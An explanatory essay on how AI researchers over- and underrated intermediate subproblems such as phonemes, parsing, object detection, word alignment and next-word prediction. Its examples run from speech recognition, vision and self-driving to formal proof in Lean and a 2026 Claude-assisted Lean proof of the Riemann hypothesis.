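A conventional speech recogniser is a pipeline whose stages come from phonetics. It cuts the recording into frames, usually a hundredth of a second apart. An acoustic model estimates which phoneme, or basic speech sound, each frame belongs to. A pronunciation dictionary lists the phonemes of each word, and a language model chooses between word sequences that sound alike, such as "I ate apples" and "I eight apples". The recogniser looks for the words *W* that maximise

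P(audio | phonemes) × P(phonemes | *W*) × P(*W*)

with one factor each from the acoustic model, the dictionary and the language model.

Each stage took a great deal of expert work. *Exploring Architectures, Data and Units For Streaming End-to-End Speech Recognition with RNN-Transducer* (2018) describes a conventional Google system with a dictionary of hundreds of thousands of pronunciations written by experts. The stages also had to fit together. A phoneme's sound depends on its neighbours, so Lüscher, Beck and colleagues (2019), in *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech*, used about 12,000 labels for variants of the 40 or so English phonemes. They built an older kind of statistical recogniser to assign a label to each frame, then trained a neural network on those labels.

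Neural networks thus entered speech recognition as an improved component of the old design. In the system of Lüscher and colleagues, replacing the older acoustic model with a neural one reduced the word error rate on clear recordings from 8.4 to 4.4 percent. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "I ate two red apples" and the recogniser writes "I eight two apples", one word is wrong and one is missing out of five, so the rate is 40 percent.

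A direct system replaces the whole chain with one network, like Google's neural translator but with audio as input. It writes the transcript a few letters at a time, based on the audio and what it has written so far. It is trained on recordings with transcripts, so nobody has to mark phonemes or write a dictionary. An early system of this kind, described in *Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015), had an error rate of 14.1 percent on Google voice searches, or 10.3 percent with a separate language model. Google's conventional system had an error rate of 8.0 percent.

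Two years later, a sequence-to-sequence system had overtaken the best conventional one. Chiu, Sainath and colleagues (2017), in *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, improved the design, partly by having it output pieces of words instead of single letters. On a voice search task with 12,500 hours of training audio, their system had a word error rate of 5.6 percent, compared with 6.7 percent for the best conventional system. On dictation, the rates were 4.1 and 5.0 percent.

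Lüscher and colleagues compared the two designs on much less data, using audiobook recordings. Their results show that the direct design depended strongly on the amount of data.

| Training audio | Test recordings | Phoneme-based system (% errors) | Direct system (% errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | Clear | 5.8 | 14.7 |
| 100 hours | Harder | 18.6 | 40.8 |
| 960 hours | Clear | 4.4 | 4.8 |
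| 960 hours | Harder | 10.0 | 15.4 |

This comparison is a little unfair to the direct system, because only the phoneme-based one had a separate language model. But when Lüscher and colleagues improved both systems and gave each a strong language model, the phoneme-based one still had lower error rates with 960 hours of training data. It got 2.3 percent versus 2.8 percent on clear recordings, and 5.0 percent versus 9.3 percent on harder ones. Direct systems using the methods of the late 2010s therefore seem to have caught up somewhere between about 1,000 and 12,500 hours. This range is rough because the audiobook and voice search tests differ in much more than the amount of data.

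The amount of data a direct system needed to beat a phoneme-based one also fell as methods improved. Switchboard is a collection of about 300 hours of telephone conversations. *Improved training of end-to-end attention models for speech recognition* (2018) reports an error rate of 13.1 percent on a Switchboard test for a direct system and 8.3 percent for a phoneme-based one. The survey *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023) reports 5.4 percent for the best direct system trained on those 300 hours and 6.6 percent for the best phoneme-based one. Part of the improvement came from using the same recordings more effectively, for example by blanking out random stretches of sound so the network learned to cope with gaps.

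Explicit phonemes and hand-written dictionaries were therefore a temporary aid, though very useful while data were scarce. Direct systems also seem to learn something about phonemes on their own. In 2017 Yonatan Belinkov and James Glass trained probes on a network that turned audio into letters, and could identify phonemes from its middle layers with fair accuracy. The language model, which predicts the next word, remained useful after systems stopped using dictionaries.

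### Vision

David Marr, a neuroscientist at MIT, gave vision research its best-known list of stages in his 1982 book *Vision*. On his account, a visual system first finds edges and other sharp changes in brightness. From these and other clues, such as the slight difference between the two eyes' images, it works out how far away each visible surface is and which way it faces. It then builds a three-dimensional description of the objects, which it can compare with shapes in memory. Marr was mainly trying to explain human vision, but his theory also gave engineers a list of problems to work on and an order to follow.

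Engineers who wanted to recognise objects often skipped the middle stage and worked on better features, which are measurements of an image that help identify what is in it. The most successful was David Lowe's SIFT, from 1999. SIFT finds small patches that stand out from their surroundings, divides each patch into a grid of 16 cells, and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell. The resulting 128 numbers stay nearly the same when the object appears larger, smaller or rotated. A recognition program collected thousands of these descriptions from a photograph, summarised them, and passed the summary to a classifier that learned from data, although the features themselves were designed by hand.

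The ImageNet contest of 2012 tested this approach against a network that learned its own features. Contestants had about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among a program's five guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, that took in raw pixels. Its error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best team, which combined SIFT with other hand-designed features. The winners had also trained on some extra images, but without them their error rate was still only 16.4 percent. Most of the field switched to neural networks within a few years.

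Many of the units in AlexNet's first layer learned to respond to edges at particular angles, although nobody had programmed them to. Researchers had been right that edges were useful, but they had wrongly thought that people needed to design the detectors.

The contest tested only naming, though, and a program can recognise a leopard without estimating its distance. A machine that moves around needs that estimate, so Marr's middle stage might matter a good deal more for action. By the late 2010s, however, researchers were training networks to turn pixels directly into movements, hoping the networks would learn any necessary perception in the process.

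Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019), in *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, ran an oracle test of that hope, like the one Carpuat and Wu had wanted for word senses. They used video games because the software contains an exact description of every scene. In *Grand Theft Auto V*, an agent (a program that controls a vehicle or character) drove through a city or rode a dirt bike along rough trails. In a version of *Doom*, it fought enemies in a maze. One agent received only the image. Another also received perfect answers to several standard vision problems: the distance to every point, a label such as "road" or "vehicle" for every pixel, the motion of each pixel and, in the driving game, the true colour of each surface.

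The driving agents learned to imitate the game's autopilot from about three and a half hours of play. Zhou and colleagues tested them in parts of the map they had never visited, on 40 routes averaging about 250 metres. An agent succeeded if it came within five metres of its target without damaging the vehicle. The perfect answers roughly doubled the success rate in the city and on the trails. In the maze, agents given these answers killed over 20 percent more enemies. Distances and pixel labels helped most, while motion and surface colour seemed to help less.

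Perfect answers aren't available outside a game, so Zhou and colleagues also trained a fairly simple network to estimate them from the image. Agents that received these imperfect estimates did significantly better than image-only agents on all three tasks. The larger network doesn't explain the improvement, because a control agent with the same structure that learned only from the autopilot's steering needed about ten times as much data to match the agent with estimates on the driving tasks. Even with that much data, the control agent did not match the agent with perfect answers.

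All the driving agents did almost perfectly on the routes they had trained on. In the city, the control agent completed 97 percent of those routes, the same as the agent with perfect answers. The agents differed only in new places, where the control agent did worse, apparently because it had learned details of its training routes that didn't help elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues therefore reject the idea that explicit vision only speeds up learning, since more practice on the same routes would not have closed the gap.

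This experiment is some of the best evidence for an intermediate subproblem, because it changed the component and kept the task the same. It supports a progress claim but doesn't show that explicit vision is necessary, since the image-only agents also reached some of their targets. The agents with estimates had also learned from more information, because their training used correct distances and labels. Above all, three and a half hours is very little experience. Direct speech systems also did badly with little data, and the driving agents that learned only from steering were still improving as their data grew. The experiment can't show whether explicit vision would still help a car with millions of hours of experience.

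### Driving

Despite their extensive experience, self-driving companies still disagree about whether to divide driving into subproblems. In a modular design, a perception component lists the objects around the car, another component predicts where they will go, a planner chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. In a pure end-to-end design, one network takes in the sensor data and outputs the driving commands or the path.

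If a self-driving car with a modular system brakes late for a cyclist, engineers can check the logs to see whether perception missed her, prediction got her path wrong, or the planner left too little room. They can also test perception by itself on thousands of recorded cyclists. But the planner receives only what the earlier components pass on. If they report the cyclist's position and speed but not that she is looking over her shoulder, the planner has no sign that she is about to swerve. An end-to-end network could learn from examples that the glance matters, but when it brakes late, it may produce no list of objects for engineers to check.

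Component tests are valuable because testing a whole car takes so long. If a fleet drives *m* miles without a death, one can be 95 percent confident only that its death rate per mile is below about 3/*m*. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used this calculation to show that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that it was no worse than American drivers, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A major change to the software would then put much of that evidence in doubt. Component tests are quicker, though good components can still fail in combination.

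Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, uses a hybrid. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with three main parts. The first combines data from the cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and quickly identifies objects. The second, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, this part can suggest turning around even if the lane is clear. The third predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. The parts exchange learned vectors as well as explicit objects and road elements, and during training the error signal passes back through all of them. A separate layer checks each proposed path.

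This combination shows that a system can be both modular and end-to-end. In an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov pointed out that a company can keep separate modules and still train them together. Waymo also needs explicit representations of objects for tasks other than choosing a path: checking the car's plans, running realistic simulations efficiently and scoring the car's driving. An intermediate representation can therefore help people verify a system even if the system could drive without it.

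Tesla has gone further towards a single network and relies on cameras. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, told a conference in 2025 that the company had liked its earlier modular approach because it was easier to debug, but had found "codifying human values" very difficult. A driver may have to choose between going through a deep puddle and briefly crossing into an empty oncoming lane, and it's hard to write a rule for every such choice. IT之家's *特斯拉FSD v15早期版本已上路，Robotaxi车队率先搭载* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Tesla's driverless taxis were using an early release of version 15 of this software and, according to Elluswamy, had covered more than 380,000 miles without supervision.

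Other companies also combine the approaches. NVIDIA's driver-assistance system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end network alongside a classical safety system. NVIDIA described a newer design in which a layer compares the paths proposed by a classical system and a reasoning model and selects one, according to 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored conference report. Wayve, a British company known for end-to-end driving, includes a "safety expert sub-system" in a diagram of its model, but Understanding AI could not find out how it works.

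Waymo argues that its experience favours the hybrid. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) recommends fewer and larger models but calls the separate checking layer "non-negotiable". Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers.

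Waymo's safety record is much stronger evidence than Tesla's. Even if Tesla's taxis had no crashes in 380,000 miles, the 3/*m* rule would show only that they crash less than about once every 127,000 miles. But Waymo's cars also have detailed maps and more kinds of sensors, so their record can't show how much the explicit objects contribute. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo's models saw far better with all the sensors than with some removed, but that ablation didn't test the modules. Waymo also has a commercial reason to want regulators to adopt standards that its rivals would find hard to meet.

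A hybrid system can still make serious mistakes. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, 2026, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that in one case three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101. No one was hurt, and the incidents don't show that an end-to-end car would have done better.

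Anguelov said in 2025 that there was "no consensus yet" on whether a driving system should have one component or several. Understanding AI points out that if the part of Waymo's system that identifies objects stopped adding much, Waymo could remove it, which would leave a model very similar to Tesla's and Wayve's. Explicit object detection would then have been a temporary aid to driving, though Waymo would still need another way to check the car's plans.

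## Subproblems that were underrated or that lasted

Speech recognisers and translation systems had routinely used next-word prediction for decades before 2020, but hardly anyone expected it to become more than a component. This was the opposite of researchers' mistake with parsing, which they had overrated. In other cases they were right to work on a subproblem, though sometimes for reasons they hadn't foreseen.

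### Next-word prediction as a component

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, produced imitation English by choosing each word according to how often it follows the word before. Three years later he had a person guess an unfamiliar text one character at a time, and 69 percent of the first guesses were right. Shannon wanted to measure how much information English text carries, not to propose a way for machines to understand it.

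Many linguists thought such statistics had little to do with language. In 1957 Noam Chomsky observed that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not. He argued that a statistical model would have to treat the two alike, because neither had ever occurred in English. In 1969 he called the probability of a sentence "an entirely useless" notion. But the 1957 argument holds only for a model that gives all unseen sentences the same probability. In 2000 Fernando Pereira trained a simple model that sorted words into classes, and it gave the grammatical sentence a probability about 200,000 times higher than the reversed one.

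Engineers found a use for these probabilities in speech recognition. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that the IBM speech group divided the job between an acoustic model and a language model, and coined both terms. A linguist on loan to the group had promised to "just make a little grammar" for the language model but never did, so the group counted three-word sequences in IBM's office correspondence instead. Many valid sequences never occurred there, and a count of zero would have stopped the recogniser from ever producing them. The group therefore combined three frequencies: how often a word followed the previous two words, how often it followed the previous one, and how often it occurred at all.

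IBM also introduced the standard measure of a language model, perplexity. If the model gives the words that actually occur the probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words someone says, the product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better, and a model that was always certain and always right would score 1. Perplexity can also describe how hard a task is. IBM's first artificial test language had a perplexity of about 7, while the one used in a rival government-funded programme had a perplexity of 2, so the rival systems were in effect choosing between two words at a time.

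Improving the language model helped speech recognition less than one might expect. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (2001) combined the best techniques of its day and cut perplexity by 38 to 50 percent, but word errors fell by only 8.9 percent. Even the IBM group considered its three-word model crude, and Jelinek writes that they were "sure" a grammatical approach would be better. They tried adding parts of speech, but it didn't help. In 1987 they commissioned a treebank to learn a grammar from data.

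That year they also applied the same two-part design to translation. An anonymous reviewer for a 1988 conference rejected the first results, writing that the field had recognised by 1950 that the statistical approach was mistaken, and that "the crude force of computers is not science". The reviewer was objecting to statistical translation as a whole, but the language model was one of its two parts.

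### Och's result of 2005

Franz Och, who led Google's work on translation, showed how much translation improved when the language model was trained on more text. Och (2005), in *Statistical Machine Translation*, a tutorial given that September, varied only the amount of English used to train the language model in an Arabic-to-English system. The BLEU score rose by about half a point each time the amount of news text doubled, from 75 million words to 18 billion, for a total gain of about four points. It rose again when Google added a second language model trained on 219 billion words from the web.

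Doubling the amount of translated text helped more, adding about 2.5 points, but translated text is scarce, while untranslated English text is easy to collect. Och's list of the field's "surprises" included the fact that the best systems used no parser, no WordNet and no separate word-sense disambiguation.

Och had shown the same kind of chart in a talk earlier that year. Saphra and colleagues describe the audience as "visibly shaken" to see years of research made inconsequential within a minute. Academics worried about grant applications they had already submitted, and doctoral students about unfinished dissertations. This account relies on the memory of one co-author who was there, and some details may be exaggerated. In it, the largest system learned from well over a trillion words, but Och's September slides still list that as a goal.

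The rise was steady but slow. Another four points from news text would have taken 240 times as much again, or more than four trillion words. Google's model stored counts for 45.6 billion different five-word sequences, two thirds of which had occurred only once. Counting also treats each sequence as unrelated to all the others, so a model that has often seen "a red truck" learns nothing from it about "a red lorry". In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had proposed a neural language model that represents words as vectors. Similar words get similar vectors, so what the model learns about one also applies to the others. Such networks took years to become fast enough to train on large amounts of text.

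### From component to general system

GPT-3, a neural language model with 175 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 20.5 on news text from the Penn Treebank, compared with about 141 for a good model that counted five-word sequences. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the older model learned only from the treebank's own million or so words.

Language models' ability to take on new tasks surprised people more. Many tasks can be written as text to be continued. After "cheese in French is", the most probable next word is *fromage*, and after "48 + 76 =" it is 124. A model is unlikely to get every such sum right unless it has learned to add. OpenAI found that GPT-3 could add any pair of two-digit numbers after seeing some worked examples, while a version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of these sums right.

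Few researchers expected the transformer to succeed as it did. In 2017 one research team concluded that it was "clearly just a flash in the pan", a member of the team told Quanta Magazine. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas still thinks it is the wrong model of how to process language, but he hadn't realised that such a model "could do amazing things" with enough data. The researcher Sam Bowman said that after BERT, the background assumption was that transformers wouldn't get much better without new breakthroughs.

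In 2020, shortly after GPT-3 came out, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument against language models as a route to understanding. They imagined two people on separate islands who send messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and starts replying in place of one of them. It can keep up small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it can't help because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. Bender and Koller concluded that a model trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They also tested GPT-2, which gave useless replies to the bear message and couldn't reliably add small numbers.

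Their practical examples were soon outdated, since GPT-3 could already add. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that he set out to show that GPT-3 was a party trick but, after several attempts, had to admit to his group that it was more than that. Yejin Choi, who studies common sense in AI, found GPT-3's common-sense knowledge "about two-thirds good", while GPT-2's had been close to worthless. Better answers don't settle whether such a model means anything by its words. Later systems also learn from images and feedback on their answers, so they are a less direct test of what text alone can teach.

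### Word alignment and attention

Word alignment is the task of marking which words in a sentence correspond to which words in its translation. Statistical translation systems learned from millions of translated sentences, but nobody had marked the matching words in them. A program could work out the matches if it had a dictionary that gave the probability of each translation, but it needed the matches to build that dictionary.

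The IBM group solved this by starting with a guess and improving the matches and the dictionary in turn. Suppose the only data are *das Haus* with "the house" and *das Auto* with "the car". At first the program treats all pairings as equally likely, so *Haus* has a 50 percent chance of matching "house". But "the" occurs with *das* in both examples and with *Haus* in only one, so the new dictionary makes *Haus* a less likely translation of "the". When the program works out the matches again, the chance that *Haus* goes with "house" rises to 67 percent, then to 74 percent, and eventually approaches certainty.

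The system then used these matches to extract its table of phrase translations, so errors in word alignment could spread to everything else. Researchers tried to reduce these errors. They had bilingual people mark the matches in a few hundred sentences and measured each program's error rate against their answers. In one of the better results, Abraham Ittycheriah and Salim Roukos of IBM cut this rate from 23.7 to 12.2 percent in 2005, and BLEU rose by between 0.9 and 2.0 points on three tests. Another group cut the error rate for French from 16.6 to 13.6 percent and gained 0.2 BLEU points.

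Och, who had written much of the standard alignment software, reported only a "very weak relationship" between the quality of alignments and the quality of translations. He found that cutting English words to their first four or five letters before aligning them did no harm. Vilar, Popović and Ney (2006), in *AER*, tested the assumption that better alignments give better translations and found that it doesn't always hold. In a lecture, Fraser (2008) counted dozens of papers that reported better alignments, few of which reported any translation results.

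One explanation is that the alignment error rate measured the wrong thing. Fraser and Marcu (2007) confirmed that it predicted BLEU scores poorly and developed a measure that predicted them better. A phrase-based system could not run without alignments, so an ablation would have shown that they were essential, even though most of the work on improving them improved translation little.

Neural translation then removed the task. The first neural systems squeezed the whole source sentence into one fixed list of numbers before translating, and did badly on long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the network look back at the source for each word it wrote. For output word *i*, a small network gives every source word *j* a score *e*ᵢⱼ for how relevant it is at that point. The system turns the scores into weights that add up to one,

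αᵢⱼ = exp(*e*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*e*ᵢₖ)

and passes on the average of the source words' vectors, weighted by α. If the next French word should be *zone*, from "European Economic Area", most of the weight can fall on "Area". All of these steps are smooth functions, so training on translations alone can adjust the scores, and nobody has to mark matching words. On an English-to-French test, BLEU rose from 17.8 to 26.8.

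The three researchers described this as "jointly learning to align and translate" and called the scoring network an alignment model. The name *attention* was a late addition. It is less clear how much the old subproblem inspired the idea. Bahdanau later traced it to school translation exercises, in which a student's eyes move back and forth between the two texts. Either way, researchers working on word alignment had already described precisely what the network needed to do.

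The transformer kept attention from the 2014 design and dropped most of the rest. It also used attention between words of the same sentence, so the method soon spread well beyond translation. Attention doesn't need to produce good word alignments to be useful. In 2017 Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles found that a German-to-English system translated well even though its attention weights often pointed to the word next to the right one.

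### Test sets and labelled text

The IBM group's wish for a better grammar led to large collections of text, which proved more lasting than any grammar. In 1987 Jelinek asked the US defence research agency to support a large American collection of text with grammatical annotation. The discussions that followed led to the Linguistic Data Consortium, based at the University of Pennsylvania. By 2005 the consortium was distributing more than 150 million words of text in Arabic and English and more than 200 million in Chinese and English. These texts were the main training material for the translation systems that did not use parse trees.

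In the same tutorial, Och asked whether annotated text, apart from translations themselves, had any use in translation. It had almost no use for building translation systems, but researchers kept finding other uses for the annotated resources. Language modellers removed the parse trees from the Penn Treebank and made its news text a standard test of perplexity, on which GPT-3 scored 20.5. Others later used the trees to find out what grammar BERT had learned. WordNet, whose fine sense distinctions had caused trouble in disambiguation, supplied the categories for ImageNet, and so the labels on the photographs used to train AlexNet.

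A test set can remain useful after a method is abandoned because it specifies the right answers but not how a system should reach them. A set of translated sentences can score systems with or without a parser, and such scores showed that the parser wasn't needed. The yearly US government translation evaluation, which had 21 entrants in 2005, tested every approach on the same unseen texts.

The choice of score matters more once developers also train on it. Och trained a version of the same system for each of four measures, and each version did best on its own measure. The version trained on BLEU scored 20 on BLEU, while the one trained to minimise word errors made fewer of them but scored only 15 on BLEU.

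Tests also become less useful over time. By 2005, machine translations sometimes scored higher on BLEU than human translations that readers preferred. Saphra and colleagues argue that evaluation gets harder as systems improve because the remaining errors are subtler. They also argue that test questions leak into the enormous training texts of newer models.

### Lean and Mathlib

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. A very small example is

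```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that order doesn't matter when adding two natural numbers. The part after it is the proof, which here only cites a fact from the library. If someone cited the corresponding fact about multiplication instead, a small part of Lean called the kernel would reject the proof.

According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), Lean's main library, Mathlib, has more than two million lines of curated code and covers most of an undergraduate mathematics degree and a good deal beyond. Like Cyc, it is a large store of formal knowledge written mostly by hand, in this case by volunteers who began in 2017.

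For years, formal proof remained a niche because it took so much labour. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, cites a project to verify the core of an operating system, in which engineers spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the software. Language models changed this quickly. In early 2026, Taylor, who had taken one course in Lean, used them to formalise two research papers in Lean within a month.

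Lean is useful to AI systems partly because it can definitively check whether a proof is correct. A model can try thousands of proofs, keep the ones that Lean accepts and learn from them, without a mathematician reading any. DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way to solve Olympiad problems. According to a timeline on the Lean website, another system, AxiomProver, solved eight of the twelve problems in the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

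The most important case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read.

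The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two programs confirmed that the theorem it proved was the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it, and several independently written kernels accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo and reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

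Mathlib's part in this was small but hard to replace. Loeffler and Stoll had added the theory of the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis to the library, as they describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Experts had therefore vetted the question before any machine answered it. Claude could prove everything else it needed that Mathlib lacked, and Alpöge's files are about eight times the size of the whole library.

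Cyc had no such way around a missing rule. Lean accepts any valid proof, however the prover found it. Langley points out that once the statement is right, only the existence of a proof matters, at least in theory. Five days after the first release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the Riemann proof, about 76,000 lines long, which the same kernels also accepted. Mathematics is also unusually easy to formalize, since the definition of a prime number doesn't accumulate exceptions as rules about everyday life do.

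However, a correct proof of the wrong statement is worthless, and Lean can't check whether a statement matches what the user meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't said that it did. The risk is greatest where Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. An AI system from the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, but the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

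More capable provers also need a more reliable checker. After two rounds of repairs in August, Lean's creator de Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding flaws in software, including Lean's kernel. Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Under close supervision, Claude wrote one of them and a proof that the kernel's checking method can't accept a contradiction if standard set theory is sound.

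People who maintain such libraries doubt that AI-written proofs can replace the libraries. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) want formal proofs that mathematicians can reuse and learn from. They describe a team that received AI-generated code for a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions. The team threw the code away because cleaning it up took more effort than starting again, though they also used AI for the new version. The Riemann proof raises the same difficulty. Two days after its release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft explaining it in ordinary mathematical language, but the draft did not fully prove thirteen steps that the argument relied on.

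## Why the judgments went wrong

Researchers overrated parsing, word-sense disambiguation and hand-written knowledge, and they underrated next-word prediction. These misjudgments had several causes, which lay in how engineers built systems, how the field measured progress and what researchers believed.

### Errors that multiply along a chain

The six-stage pipeline described earlier is one case of a general rule. Suppose stages 1 to *n* are right independently, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and any mistake spoils the result. The whole system is then right with probability

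*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If a system has five stages that each succeed 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole system succeeds about 77 percent of the time. This limits what work on a single stage can achieve. Making one stage perfect raises the system's success rate only to 81 percent. For the whole system to reach 95 percent, every stage would need to reach about 99 percent.

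Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a long, badly written sentence tends to cause trouble at every stage. The system is right 95 percent of the time if all five stages fail on the same sentences, and 75 percent of the time if no two fail on the same sentence. Some early mistakes also do no harm. A parser can wrongly conclude that the street is in Alice's car, and the French translation can still be correct because it has the same two readings.

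A more basic problem arises when a stage commits to one answer. Suppose a disambiguator reads "He spent the morning at the bank" and gives the financial sense a probability of 60 percent. If it passes on only the label "financial", the next stage can't tell that the choice was uncertain and has no basis for revising it when the following sentence mentions fishing.

The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, makes this precise. Let T be the correct translation, S the source text, Y the output of an intermediate stage and Z the final output. If each step receives only the output of the step before it, then

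I(T; Z) ≤ I(T; Y) ≤ I(T; S)

where I(A; B) measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. In words, later processing can't restore information about the right answer that an earlier stage threw away. A later stage can still apply general knowledge, such as which senses are common, but it can't recover what was particular to this text.

The inequality also applies to the layers of a neural network, but those layers pass on long vectors instead of single labels, and training on the final output adjusts what each layer discards. In a pipeline, people decided in advance which distinctions to keep.

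The cases so far only partly fit this explanation. Carpuat and Wu got no benefit from imposing a disambiguator's choices on a translation system. They later got one from passing on probabilities instead, though they had changed much else as well. But conventional speech recognisers were long chains, and they still beat direct systems trained on 960 hours of audio. These recognisers weighed sounds and words together rather than committing to each phoneme in turn.

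Compounding error explains the case of parsing less well. When Glavaš and Vulić taught BERT to parse, the model kept access to the whole sentence, so errors could not compound from one stage to the next. The training still brought almost no benefit in English. Compounding error is therefore a problem with pipelines more than with the subproblems inside them.

### Dependence that ran the other way

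Pipelines put disambiguation and parsing before understanding. But Bar-Hillel's "pen" and the phrase "in her car" showed that the hard cases take knowledge of the world, so solving them depended on general ability. The easy cases needed little work, since a program that always picked a word's most frequent sense already got about 65 percent right.

If this explanation is correct, specialised work should stall on the hard cases, and scores should rise when more capable general models arrive, even if nobody designed them for the task. Word-sense disambiguation fits this pattern well. Progress in specialised systems slowed around 2020, and general language models have since come close to matching a human expert. Progress on the pronoun problems of the Winograd challenge followed much the same course.

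A related mistake is to assume that a program which does one human-like thing has started on a path to general intelligence. Bar-Hillel called this "the fallacy of the first step," as Koch and Peterson (2024) recount in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. Early AI programs solved small puzzles or moved blocks around in a simulated world, but their methods seldom carried over to larger problems because the number of possibilities to consider grew exponentially.

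People can still easily get the order of subproblems wrong. After ChatGPT came out, many people in India planned to have language models work in English and to put a translation system in front of them, Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India told Quanta Magazine. This would have made translation, once an end task, a stage in a pipeline. Bali objected with the example of a maths problem in which John and Mary divide a key lime pie. Most readers of a literal Hindi version would wonder what a key lime pie is. To replace the pie with something familiar, the translation system would need some of the understanding that the language model was supposed to provide.

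Reversed dependence doesn't explain every case. IBM's researchers matched words across languages by counting, which required no understanding of the text, and speech recognisers identified phonemes fairly well without using the meaning of what was said. Lenat himself had described the circle in which reading requires knowledge and knowledge comes from reading, but he wrongly thought that only hand-written facts could break it.

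### Gains that shrink with scale

A component's value depends on the scale at which someone measures it. For a training scale *s*, its gain is

G(*s*) = (end-task score with the component at *s*) − (end-task score without it at *s*)

An ablation gives this number at one scale. The mistake is to treat it as a fixed property of the component.

Speech recognition is a rare case with comparable measurements at two scales. In the audiobook experiments, a phoneme-based system trained on 100 hours of audio made 8.9 fewer errors per hundred words on clear recordings than a direct system, which did not use phonemes. With 960 hours, that advantage fell to 0.4. On harder recordings, it fell from 22.2 to 5.4. On Google's voice search task, with 12,500 hours, the direct system made 1.1 fewer errors per hundred words, though this was a different test with different systems. A team with only 100 hours of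 audio could easily have concluded that good recognisers would always need phonemes.

Some of this shrinkage is unavoidable, because a better system has fewer errors left to remove. But the share of errors that the phoneme-based design removed also fell, from 61 to 8 percent on clear recordings and from 54 to 35 percent on harder ones. The direct system had evidently learned from the larger training set much of what the phonemes had supplied.

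In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, turned this pattern into a general account of AI research. He argues that most researchers work as if the available computation were constant, although much more becomes available "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project". In his view, building in human knowledge is satisfying and helps at first, but later it stops helping and even gets in the way. The breakthrough then comes from methods that can use more computation, mainly search and learning. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

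In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argues that researchers should build in methods for discovering structure rather than the structure people have already discovered. People sometimes misread this as advice to build in nothing. He allows that the two approaches need not conflict, but in practice researchers who work on one have less time for the other.

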